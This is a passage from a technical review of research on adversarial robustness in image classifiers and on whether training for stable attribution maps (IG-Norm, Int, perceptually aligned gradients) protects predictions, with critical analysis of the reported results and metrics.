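IG-Norm protected predictions far better than ordinary training did, but its accuracy under attack was 7 to 18 percentage points lower than adversarial training's. Its worst result was on the flowers dataset, where λ was only 0.1 and the bound is weakest. IG-Sum-Norm trailed adversarial training by 3 to 6 points on three datasets and led by 5 on the flowers dataset. It also kept more of the top-attributed pixels than adversarial training did on every dataset.

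Chen and colleagues describe their networks' accuracy under attack as comparable to that of adversarial training and sometimes better. It was better only on the flower dataset, where IG-Sum-Norm classified 64 of the 136 test images correctly under attack and adversarial training classified 57. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also say their networks' explanations were consistently more stable. This is true of IG-Sum-Norm, but IG-Norm had a lower Kendall's tau than adversarial training on both Fashion-MNIST and the flower dataset.

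The MNIST baseline looks sound. Mądry and colleagues used the same architecture and measured 91.8% accuracy under a single 100-step run, close to the 92.47% here. The traffic-sign results are less convincing, because the undefended network kept 21.05% accuracy. PGD usually reduces such networks to near-zero accuracy, so this attack probably missed some adversarial examples.

### The opposite result

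In 2020, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, repeated the MNIST comparison with a small network of three convolutional layers. They ran 200 PGD steps on 200 test images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| IG-Norm | 98.5% | 89.5% | 41.0% | 0.5% |
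| IG-Sum-Norm | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% | 88.0% |

At the full budget, the IG-Norm network classified only one of 200 images correctly. On a second MNIST network, with two convolutional layers and max-pooling, IG-Norm achieved 5.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and 0% at 0.3, where adversarial training achieved 53.5%.

On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that IG-Norm's accuracy at 8/255 is 23.0% under 200 PGD steps but 0.0% under 10. A longer attack should not be weaker, and the two tables list the same sets of figures beside different methods, so some rows are probably mislabelled. The 0.0% is more believable because the IG-Norm network also scored 0.0% under three attacks that perturb an image's JPEG encoding.

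Boopathy and colleagues also report that IG-Norm's MNIST accuracy fell from 90.5% under 10 PGD steps to 0.5% under 100. The 10-step attack probably never used the full perturbation budget. If each step moved a pixel by 0.01, the size they used in training, ten steps could move it by at most 0.1. Consistent with this, each of the ten training methods on the second MNIST network had exactly the same 10-step accuracy at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. IG-Norm's 90.5% is also close to the 89.5% it kept under 200 steps at a budget of 0.1. The drop is therefore evidence that larger perturbations defeat IG-Norm, but little evidence that the number of steps matters in itself.

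### What differed between the experiments?

Chance can't explain a gap between 81% and 0.5%, even with 200 test images. Nor can the length of the attack, since both teams ran 100 steps. The trained networks themselves must have been different, and the two set-ups differed in at least three ways:

- **Architecture.** Chen and colleagues' network ends in a layer of 1,024 fully connected units. Both of Boopathy and colleagues' networks average each feature map over the whole image before classifying it.
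- **Path segments.** Boopathy and colleagues approximated IG with 5 segments to save time. Chen and colleagues used 10 in the attack step and 50 in the gradient step.
- **Budget during training.** Chen and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 throughout. Boopathy and colleagues began with 2,000 ordinary updates and then raised the budget steadily, so that it reached 0.3 only at the end.

None of these is a full explanation, because IG-Sum-Norm worked under the same conditions. It reached 88.0% in Boopathy and colleagues' tests, close to the 88.17% that Chen and colleagues had reported. The problem, whatever its cause, was serious only when the objective had no separate term for the loss on the attacked image.

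The architecture may have made the task harder, since even adversarial training reached only 53.5% on the second network. Chen and colleagues had trained one MNIST network with 10 segments in both steps, and it still kept 78% accuracy under attack, so the number of segments could explain the result only if five work much worse than ten. Neither paper changes these conditions one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

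### Why didn't the upper bound protect the network?

A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If an attack succeeds on 99.5% of images, the average worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.995 × ln 2, which is still about 0.69. Boopathy and colleagues used λ = 1, so the exact IG-Norm objective on those test images must have been at least as high, and although the bound held, the objective was too high for the bound to guarantee anything.

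Training may have measured the penalty correctly but failed to reduce it, though neither paper tests this. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was still 10 to 20 times the clean loss when training stopped, which supports this inference.

Alternatively, training may have underestimated the penalty. Suppose the loss is flat along most of the path from an image to its perturbed neighbour, but rises from 0 to 3 between 42% and 58% of the way. Dividing the path into five segments samples the gradient only at multiples of 20%, where it is zero, so the computed penalty is zero although the true one is at least 3. Using ten segments adds a sample at the midpoint and gives a penalty of about 1.9. Training could therefore lower the computed penalty by shifting steep rises between the sampled points, much as FGSM training produces steep rises that a single gradient step misses.

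Both explanations fit the success of IG-Sum-Norm, which reduces the loss on the attacked image directly, without relying on the penalty.

### A bound that uses two explanations

Boopathy and colleagues draw a different lesson, which is that a defence should stabilise the explanations of two classes at once. Let y be the correct class, y′ the class that the attacker wants, and f the class scores before softmax. Let I(x, c) be an attribution map for class c whose values add up to the score f_c(x). Their measure of how much an attack changes the explanations is

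$$D(x,x')=\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)$$

They prove that every successful attack satisfies

$$D(x,x')\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is half the margin by which the correct class outscores the attacker's class on the clean image. It doesn't depend on the perturbation, so no attack can get below it, however large its budget.

The proof takes three steps. First, a sum can't change by more than the total absolute change in its terms. Each map adds up to a class score, so

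$$f_y(x)-f_y(x')\le\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1$$

$$f_{y'}(x')-f_{y'}(x)\le\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1$$

Second, add the two inequalities and group the terms by image:

$$\big[f_{y'}(x')-f_y(x')\big]+\big[f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big]\le 2D(x,x')$$

Third, the attack succeeded, so y′ scores at least as high as y on the perturbed image, and the first bracket is therefore at least zero. Dropping it and dividing by two gives the result.

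Suppose a clean picture scores 10 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". To make "cat" win, the attacker has to close the gap of 6 by lowering the dog score, raising the cat score, or both. Those changes must show up in the two maps, so D is at least 3. A measure that used only the dog map would give no such guarantee, because the attacker could leave that map alone and raise the cat score from 4 to 10.

The bound also holds for IG maps that start from a fixed baseline. The attributions in each map add up to the input's class score minus the baseline's, and the baseline's score cancels when one map is subtracted from the other.

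In Boopathy and colleagues' tests on small networks, real attacks came close to the limit. The median values of the two sides of the inequality were 9.82 and 8.11 on MNIST, and 4.36 and 3.54 on CIFAR-10. They also built an attack that fools the classifier while changing the explanations as little as possible. Raising its budget by 60% on CIFAR-10 changed the discrepancy by about 9% when measured on the correct class alone, and by about 3% when measured on both classes.

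However, this argument doesn't fully explain why IG-Norm fails, because IG-Norm attributes the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all the classes, including the attacker's class.

### Int and Int2

The bound suggests a defence: keep the margin large and the discrepancy small. Boopathy and colleagues' method, Int, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\tilde D(x,x')\right]$$

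with γ = 0.01. A defender doesn't know which class the attacker will choose, so the modified discrepancy includes every wrong class, weighted by its probability p on the perturbed image:

$$\tilde D(x,x')=\tfrac12\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\tfrac12\sum_{c\ne y}p_c(x')\,\|I(x,c)-I(x',c)\|_1$$

If a perturbed dog picture gets a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the change in the attribution map for "cat" is multiplied by 0.7. This weighting makes the method usable but weakens the guarantee, because changes in the map for the attacker's class no longer count in full.

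Int searches for the perturbation that changes the explanations most. Int2 runs an ordinary PGD attack on the loss, then penalises the change in the explanations for the image that attack produces. Both compute the training loss on clean images only. Boopathy and colleagues also tried versions that compute it on attacked images, as adversarial training does.

Int uses class activation maps, which need no gradients. Its networks average each final feature map over all positions, then take a weighted sum of these averages for each class. Applying the weights at each position before averaging gives a coarse map of where the evidence for a class lies, and the map's values add up to the class score. Training on these maps avoids differentiating an input gradient, and an epoch of IG-Norm took at least four times as long as one of Int.

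| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.35 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 89.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Int, correct class only | 97.5% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 68.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 95.0% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 95.0% | 84.5% | 55.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 95.5% | 84.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

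The second row is the best evidence for the theory. When Boopathy and colleagues dropped the wrong classes from the penalty, accuracy on MNIST fell from 79.0% to 12.5%. With all the classes included, stabilising explanations protected predictions, though slightly less well than adversarial training at the MNIST training budget. On CIFAR-10, Int and Int2 appeared to protect predictions better than adversarial training did.

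Explanations also became more stable. On MNIST, under an attack on the class activation maps with a budget of 0.3, Kendall's tau was 0.918 for Int2, 0.857 for adversarial training and only 0.278 for IG-Norm. This comparison favours Int2 because it trained on the same kind of map that the test attacked, while IG-Norm trained on pixel attributions of the loss. Int2's advantage over adversarial training also depended on the size of the perturbation. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training had the more stable maps at 2/255 (0.912 against 0.868), but Int2 did at 8/255 (0.674 against 0.629).

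### Do the gains over adversarial training hold up?

The CIFAR-10 gains come from a comparison with a very weak baseline. Boopathy and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 17.0% accuracy at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' narrow network, whose layers have the same numbers of filters, kept 43.7% under 20 PGD steps. Boopathy and colleagues' longer attack doesn't explain the difference, because going from 10 steps to 200 lowered their network's accuracy by only about 2 points. Even their best result, 33.5%, is about 10 points below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved with ordinary adversarial training three years earlier.

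Their own results on the smaller CIFAR-10 network support the same conclusion. Adversarial training scored 28.5% there, higher than on the larger network, which suggests that something went wrong with the larger one. Int2 scored 26.0% on the smaller network. With the adversarial loss added it scored 29.5%, one point above adversarial training alone, which is a difference of two images out of 200.

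The MNIST results beyond the training budget are harder to dismiss. At a perturbation size of 0.35, adversarial training's accuracy fell to 1.0%, while Int2 kept 55.5%. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their own network just past 0.3, so the baseline's failure is normal. Int2 might have learned something more general than a threshold set for perturbations of 0.3, or it might have masked its gradients.

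Boopathy and colleagues checked for gradient masking by confirming that accuracy fell as the attack took more steps. But their one-step attack on MNIST left even the undefended network with 99.0% accuracy, whereas a full-size single step had cut Mądry and colleagues' undefended network to 6.4%. A one-step attack that barely moves the pixels will always look weaker than a longer one, whether or not the gradients are masked.

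The CIFAR-10 results also suggest a problem with the attack. The undefended network kept exactly 6.0% accuracy at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255, as if PGD had failed on the same dozen images each time. Boopathy and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year as their paper, so the figures for Int and Int2 may be much too high.

### Adding an explanation penalty to adversarial training

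A different team, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), later varied the stability of explanations while keeping adversarial training in place. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, they added a term to the training loss that measures how much random noise changes an attribution map. A positive weight on this term trains the network to produce stable maps, while a negative weight trains it to produce unstable ones.

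Neither term changed accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network kept 35.11% accuracy under 10-step PGD with adversarial training alone, 35.25% with the steadying term and 34.86% with the destabilising one. A residual network also stayed within a point of its original accuracy. If steadier maps protected predictions by themselves, the steadying term should have clearly raised accuracy and the destabilising term should have clearly lowered it.

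Chen, Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the steadying term made explanations less robust, but this conclusion depends on a questionable measure. Their attack tries to make one image's map look like another's, and they count a large remaining distance between the maps as robustness. But halving every attribution in every map cuts the squared distance to a quarter without changing any pixel's rank. The steadying term appears to have shrunk the maps in this way, because the distance was already much smaller before the attack began. The share of the starting distance that remained after the attack differed only slightly, at 41% with adversarial training alone, 36% with the steadying term and 40% with the destabilising one.

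Their Fashion-MNIST results are also suspect. The small network with the stabilising term was more accurate under attack (86.81%) than on clean images (69.88%), a reversal that Mądry and colleagues also saw when training on FGSM images went wrong. The more credible CIFAR-10 result suggests that an average-case penalty on explanations adds little to predictions that adversarial training already protects, though a worst-case penalty like IG-Norm's might behave differently.

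### Training for gradients that make sense to people

Stability and looking sensible are separate properties of an explanation. Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients that highlight recognisable features, such as the outline of a bird. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) asked whether, conversely, giving a network such gradients makes it robust.

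They first trained a teacher network adversarially and recorded its gradient maps, averaging each one over 50 noisy copies of the image and setting the weaker values to zero. A second network then trained on clean images alone to match those maps. With g for the gradient of the correct class's score and T for the teacher's map, its loss was

$$L(\theta,x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(g(x),T(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|g(x)\|_2$$

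The cosine rewards the network for pointing its gradient in the same direction as the teacher's map, and the last term keeps the gradient small. To separate the two effects, Noack and colleagues also trained on maps from an ordinary network and on teacher maps with shuffled pixels. The figures are accuracies under 40 steps of PGD:

| Training | MNIST, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.0% |
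| Matching an ordinary network's maps | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| Matching the robust teacher's maps, pixels shuffled | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Matching the robust teacher's maps | 66.9% | 14.3% |
| The robust teacher itself | 73.0% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, most of the gain came from smaller gradients, since even shuffled maps raised accuracy from 9.3% to 54.4%. The content of the maps added another 12.5 points. When Noack and colleagues varied the share of shuffled pixels from 10% to 100%, accuracy under attack fell as the share rose, even though the gradients also shrank, which should have helped. On CIFAR-10, only the robust teacher's intact maps gave any real protection.

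Noack and colleagues argue that the second network doesn't just copy its teacher's robustness, because it sometimes beat the teacher, scoring 41.2% against 32.1% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.25. But that test limited the largest change to any pixel, whereas the teacher had trained against perturbations limited by their 2-norm. On CIFAR-10, the student never matched the teacher. They don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network first.

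Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust teacher. Their best target gradients came from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change an image x to make it more typical of all images, or of images in class y. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction that makes the class more probable:

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

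They also tried a much cruder target, the direction from each image towards the average image of a class. In both cases, they trained only on clean images and tested with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Crude target | Diffusion target | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11.2% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| STL, 4/255 | 33.7% | 43.5% | 28.3% |

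All of these networks had 18 layers, and ordinary training left them with no accuracy under attack. Since no robust network was involved, these results are much better evidence than Noack and colleagues' that sensible gradients bring some real robustness. On the two CIFAR datasets, though, that robustness was only a little over half of what adversarial training gave.

The new method won easily on STL, but that dataset has only 5,000 training images, and adversarial training needs a lot of data. The diffusion model may have made up for some of the missing data. A fairer test would also have used images from the same diffusion model for adversarial training, since the best CIFAR-10 networks get much of their robustness from training on generated images.

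Ganz and colleagues also added their term to TRADES, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.54% to 45.78%. Their baseline was again low compared with the TRADES entry on RobustBench, which scores 53.08%, so the term may have made up for weak training.

Sensible gradients can also appear without much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks trained adversarially with very small perturbation budgets. Their gradients highlighted features that people recognise, and their clean accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary networks, but they were not highly robust to attack.

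## Does adversarial training also stabilise explanations?

Adversarial training usually makes attribution maps sparser, easier to recognise and harder to scramble, although its objective has no term for explanations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarially trained networks kept more of their top pixels under attack than ordinary networks did on all four datasets. But most of the evidence comes from small datasets, and the verdict depends on which property of an explanation is being measured. Three are easy to confuse:

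- A stable map changes little when the input changes slightly.
- A sensible map highlights what a person would point to, such as the outline of a bird.
- A faithful map shows what the network actually relied on.

A map can have one of these properties without the others. A blank map is stable but contains no information. A tracing of the edges in a photograph looks sensible and hardly changes under small perturbations, but it would be the same for every network. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) also scores stability and faithfulness separately, and adds a third measure, complexity, which is the number of features an explanation uses.

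### From a flat loss to a steady map

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in the box around each training image. If the loss is low everywhere in the box, it has little room to rise, so the input gradient is usually small. But top-k intersection and Kendall's tau depend on how the pixels rank by attribution, and that ranking can change even when every gradient is small. Stability therefore also depends on the network's curvature.

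*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* works this out for a one-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), where w holds the weights and H is the activation function. For a gradient map,

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sup|H''|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

The second derivative H″ measures the curvature of the activation. For an IG map with baseline u, the change is at most

$$\Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\|_2+\tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\|w\|_2^2\,\|x-u\|_2\Big)\|x'-x\|_2$$

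This bound also includes the slope H′, so a flatter function helps to steady an IG map directly.

However, these bounds give little information about how pixels are ranked. In a one-layer model every gradient is a multiple of w, so a perturbation can rescale the gradient map but can't reorder its pixels. In deeper networks a perturbation can reorder them, and the evidence for those networks is empirical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradients at neighbouring points stop pointing in similar directions when a network loses its robustness to PGD, which suggests that robust networks have less curvature.

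### Why the maps become sparse

If the loss is close to linear within the budget, adversarial training amounts to adding ε‖∇L‖₁ to the clean loss, the same kind of penalty that IG-Norm reduces to with a single path segment. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, extend this to any penalty h on the perturbation:

$$\max_\delta\big\{L(x)+\langle\delta,\nabla L(x)\rangle-h(\delta)\big\}=L(x)+h^{*}\big(\nabla L(x)\big)$$

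$$h^{*}(z)=\max_\delta\big\{\langle\delta,z\rangle-h(\delta)\big\}$$

Here h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. The usual budget lets each input coordinate change by at most ε, so h is zero inside that box and infinite outside it, and h*(∇L) is ε‖∇L‖₁. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's 2-norm to ε, h*(∇L) is ε‖∇L‖₂. The norm used to limit the perturbation therefore determines which norm of the loss gradient adversarial training keeps small.

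Training against the usual attack favours sparse loss gradients. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same 2-norm, but their 1-norms are 2 and 1.41. The training favours the second because its 1-norm is smaller, and that gradient gives one pixel no credit. The training also favours sparse gradient maps of the correct class's probability, because under cross-entropy the gradient of that probability is proportional to the loss gradient.

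The formula is only as accurate as the linear approximation. If λ limits the curvature (how fast the gradient can change), the approximation error is at most λ/2 times the squared 2-norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.74, so the error could reach about 1.5λ.

Chalasani and colleagues explain sparsity by following the weights of a one-layer model during training. After centring the data, they define a feature's strength a as the average of yx, where y is +1 or −1. For a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, the average growth in the size of its weight w in one update is at most

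$$\bar g'\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,a-\varepsilon\big)$$

where ḡ′ is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. With ε = 0.1, a positive weight on a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks, while one on a feature of strength 0.3 can grow. In ordinary training, ε is zero and both can grow. Adversarial training thus prunes weak features, and in a one-layer model a feature with no weight gets no attribution.

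Their experiments measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when a single feature has nearly all of it. They compared adversarial training with an ordinary 1-norm penalty on the weights. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of IG maps, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | Weight penalty |
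|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

The weight penalty did about as well as adversarial training for logistic regression, as the theory predicts, but much worse for deep networks. Sparse weights therefore can't be the whole reason for sparse maps in deep networks. The small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less impressive because the perturbation budget was apparently 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

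Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer as the dataset and the network grow while the budget and the penalty on the weights shrink at matching rates. They proved that the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises a combination of the average 1-norm of the gradient and a measure of complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training similar to TRADES, not Mądry and colleagues' original objective.

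Their experiments used deeper networks and ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this training lowered the gradient's 1-norm even when the perturbation budget was too small to reduce clean accuracy much. One of their sparsity measures counts gradient values below a fixed threshold, so shrinking the whole gradient would also raise it. But sparsity also rose on the Hoyer measure, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size. Training against 2-norm attacks did not produce this increase, which is good evidence for the duality argument.

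### Why the maps resemble the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, asked why the gradient maps of robust networks look like the input. They defined the alignment between an image x and the gradient of the predicted class's score Ψ as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

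For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, the alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For the image (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), both are 3. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, both are 5, the maximum for this image. The distance from an image to the boundary can increase only if the weights look more like the image or its negative.

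A ReLU network without bias terms obeys a similar rule, but biases weaken it. Let g be the gradient of the score difference between the predicted class and its closest rival, and let b be the part of that difference that comes from the biases. The estimated distance to the boundary, ρ, then satisfies

$$\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|_2}+\frac{|b|}{\|g\|_2}$$

Etmann and colleagues tested the connection on networks they made robust by penalising the squared input gradient, not by adversarial training. Across versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. The alignment term's share of the bound also rose, from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, so the more robust networks behaved more like linear models.

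Within a single ImageNet network, however, images that were harder to attack were not visibly better aligned with their gradients. The inner product between image and gradient had a median near zero, so the gradient maps resembled the photograph's negative about as often as the photograph. On MNIST, robustness and alignment were closely correlated from image to image, but median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks.

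Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether a map looks sensible. Black MNIST pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to the inner product, even where the absence of ink distinguishes one digit from another. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the score.

### Stability depends on the measure

Gong and colleagues tested the stability of attribution maps on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They perturbed the images to change the maps, limiting the 2-norm of each perturbation. Adversarially trained networks had much steadier maps than ordinary ones, even when the ordinary networks' maps were averaged over noisy copies of the image. They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with a tenth of the training data swapped. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike, so the maps depended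 less on chance differences in training.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Gong and colleagues' results on ImageNette don't contradict this, because ImageNette has few classes, even though its photographs are full-sized.

Kamath and colleagues also object to top-k intersection because it penalises harmless local shifts. If the important pixels form a line one pixel wide and the line moves sideways by one pixel, the score falls from 100% to zero, although a person would see almost the same map. Even random noise can therefore look like a strong attack, which may partly explain Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that random noise left less than 30% of the top pixels in place. Kamath and colleagues propose measures that take the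 pixels' locations into account.

The network's accuracy can also affect the result. *Rethinking Robustness* reports that IG ranked last among the attribution methods on a common sensitivity measure when the CIFAR-10 network was well trained, but fourth when it was badly trained. Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on clean images, so a comparison with ordinary networks may partly reflect the difference in accuracy.

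### Stable maps that miss the object

*Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations* (Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2022) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of defence. IG-Sum-Norm gave stable maps that were often nearly black and missed the object, while adversarial training gave recognisable maps that were easier to disrupt. All ten people who looked at IG-Sum-Norm's maps agreed that the maps did not match the object.

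A penalty on attributions can cause this, because a network can satisfy it by making its gradients small everywhere. To penalise such maps, Gali and colleagues multiplied each stability score by the map's similarity to a reference map. They used two references, the map of an adversarially trained network and the object itself, which they separated from the background by brightness:

| Dataset | Training | Top pixels kept | Combined score, adversarial map as reference | Combined score, object as reference |
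|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 62.56% | 62.56% | 58.69% |
| MNIST | IG-Sum-Norm | 72.45% | 58.42% | 54.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 46.12% | 46.12% | 42.85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-Sum-Norm | 72.08% | 51.48% | 40.25% |

Adversarial training automatically gets a perfect similarity score because its own map is the reference, so that column can't show that its maps are better. The last column is fairer. Dividing its values by the share of top pixels kept gives a rough similarity to the object of 94% and 93% for adversarial training, compared with 76% and 56% for IG-Sum-Norm. The trade-off therefore seems real on these simple images.

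On photographs of flowers, adversarial training and IG-Sum-Norm scored almost the same. Gali and colleagues used the outlines supplied with the dataset to make a copy of each attribution map that kept only the flower, then compared the copy with the original map. The top pixels overlapped by 98.96% for adversarial training and 98.45% for IG-Sum-Norm.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. Gali and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network and continued training with an IG penalty and a term that pulled its gradient maps towards those of an adversarially trained teacher. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised the share of top pixels kept from 46.12% to 72.33%, and accuracy under PGD from 73.01% to 76.52%. But some figures in the paper can't be right, so small differences in its tables deserve little weight. For example, one combined score on the flowers dataset is 0.8124, but it is calculated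 by multiplying a stability score of 0.7974 by a similarity of at most 1, so it can't be higher than 0.7974.

### Smoothing the features inside the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* changes the network to try to make its saliency maps steadier. It adds a block after the first convolutional or residual block that slightly blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the original features. Training is otherwise ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

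The study compares three networks per dataset on 1,000 test images that all three classify correctly. In the table, a higher Gini index means a sparser gradient map, a lower relative output stability (ROS) means a steadier one, and a higher ROAD score means a more faithful one:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
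| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
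| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two datasets of small images. It barely made them sparser on ImageNette, but it also gave little robustness there, so the result is a poor test of how robustness affects maps of larger photographs.

The two stability tests disagree. When random noise was added to the images, adversarial training made the maps steadier on all three datasets, and smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training had a worse ROS everywhere, and the study concludes that it harms stability relative to the network's output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced measures of this kind. With φ for the map and z for the logits, the version used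 here is

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,c\big)}$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and x′ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class.

Both parts of this fraction make adversarial training look worse. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.2, which gives a ratio of 1. If it changes a robust network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.05, the ratio is 2, so the steadier map gets the worse score. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, so tiny changes to pixels with near-zero attribution count heavily, and sparse maps have many such pixels. The worse ROS is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training makes explanations less stable. Smoothing's gain on this measure is negligible on CIFAR-10. Neither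 test used an attribution attack, so the study doesn't show whether smoothing makes maps harder to manipulate deliberately.

People did prefer the smoothed maps. In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed one easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. These ratings show that the maps look more sensible, but participants could not check whether the network had used the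 highlighted pixels.

### Are the maps more faithful?

An attribution map is faithful if the pixels it ranks highest matter most to the network's decision. The ROAD score tests this by replacing the top-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours and measuring how far the network's performance falls.

Adversarial training raised this score only slightly, if at all, for gradient maps. For IG maps, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. The gains are hard to interpret because each map was tested on the network it came from. A network that performs poorly when pixels are replaced would score higher even if its map were no better.

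Gong and colleagues used a different test, DiffROAR, which compares the class information left after deleting the highest-ranked pixels with that left after deleting the lowest-ranked ones. On ImageNette, ordinary training scored 1.81%. Adversarial training with the usual kind of budget scored 2.95% at their smallest setting, but only 1.97% at one ten times larger. Over the same range, the maps became sparser, with the Gini index rising from 0.57 to 0.66, and clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.9%. The sparsest maps were therefore hardly better than ordinary ones at identifying informative pixels.

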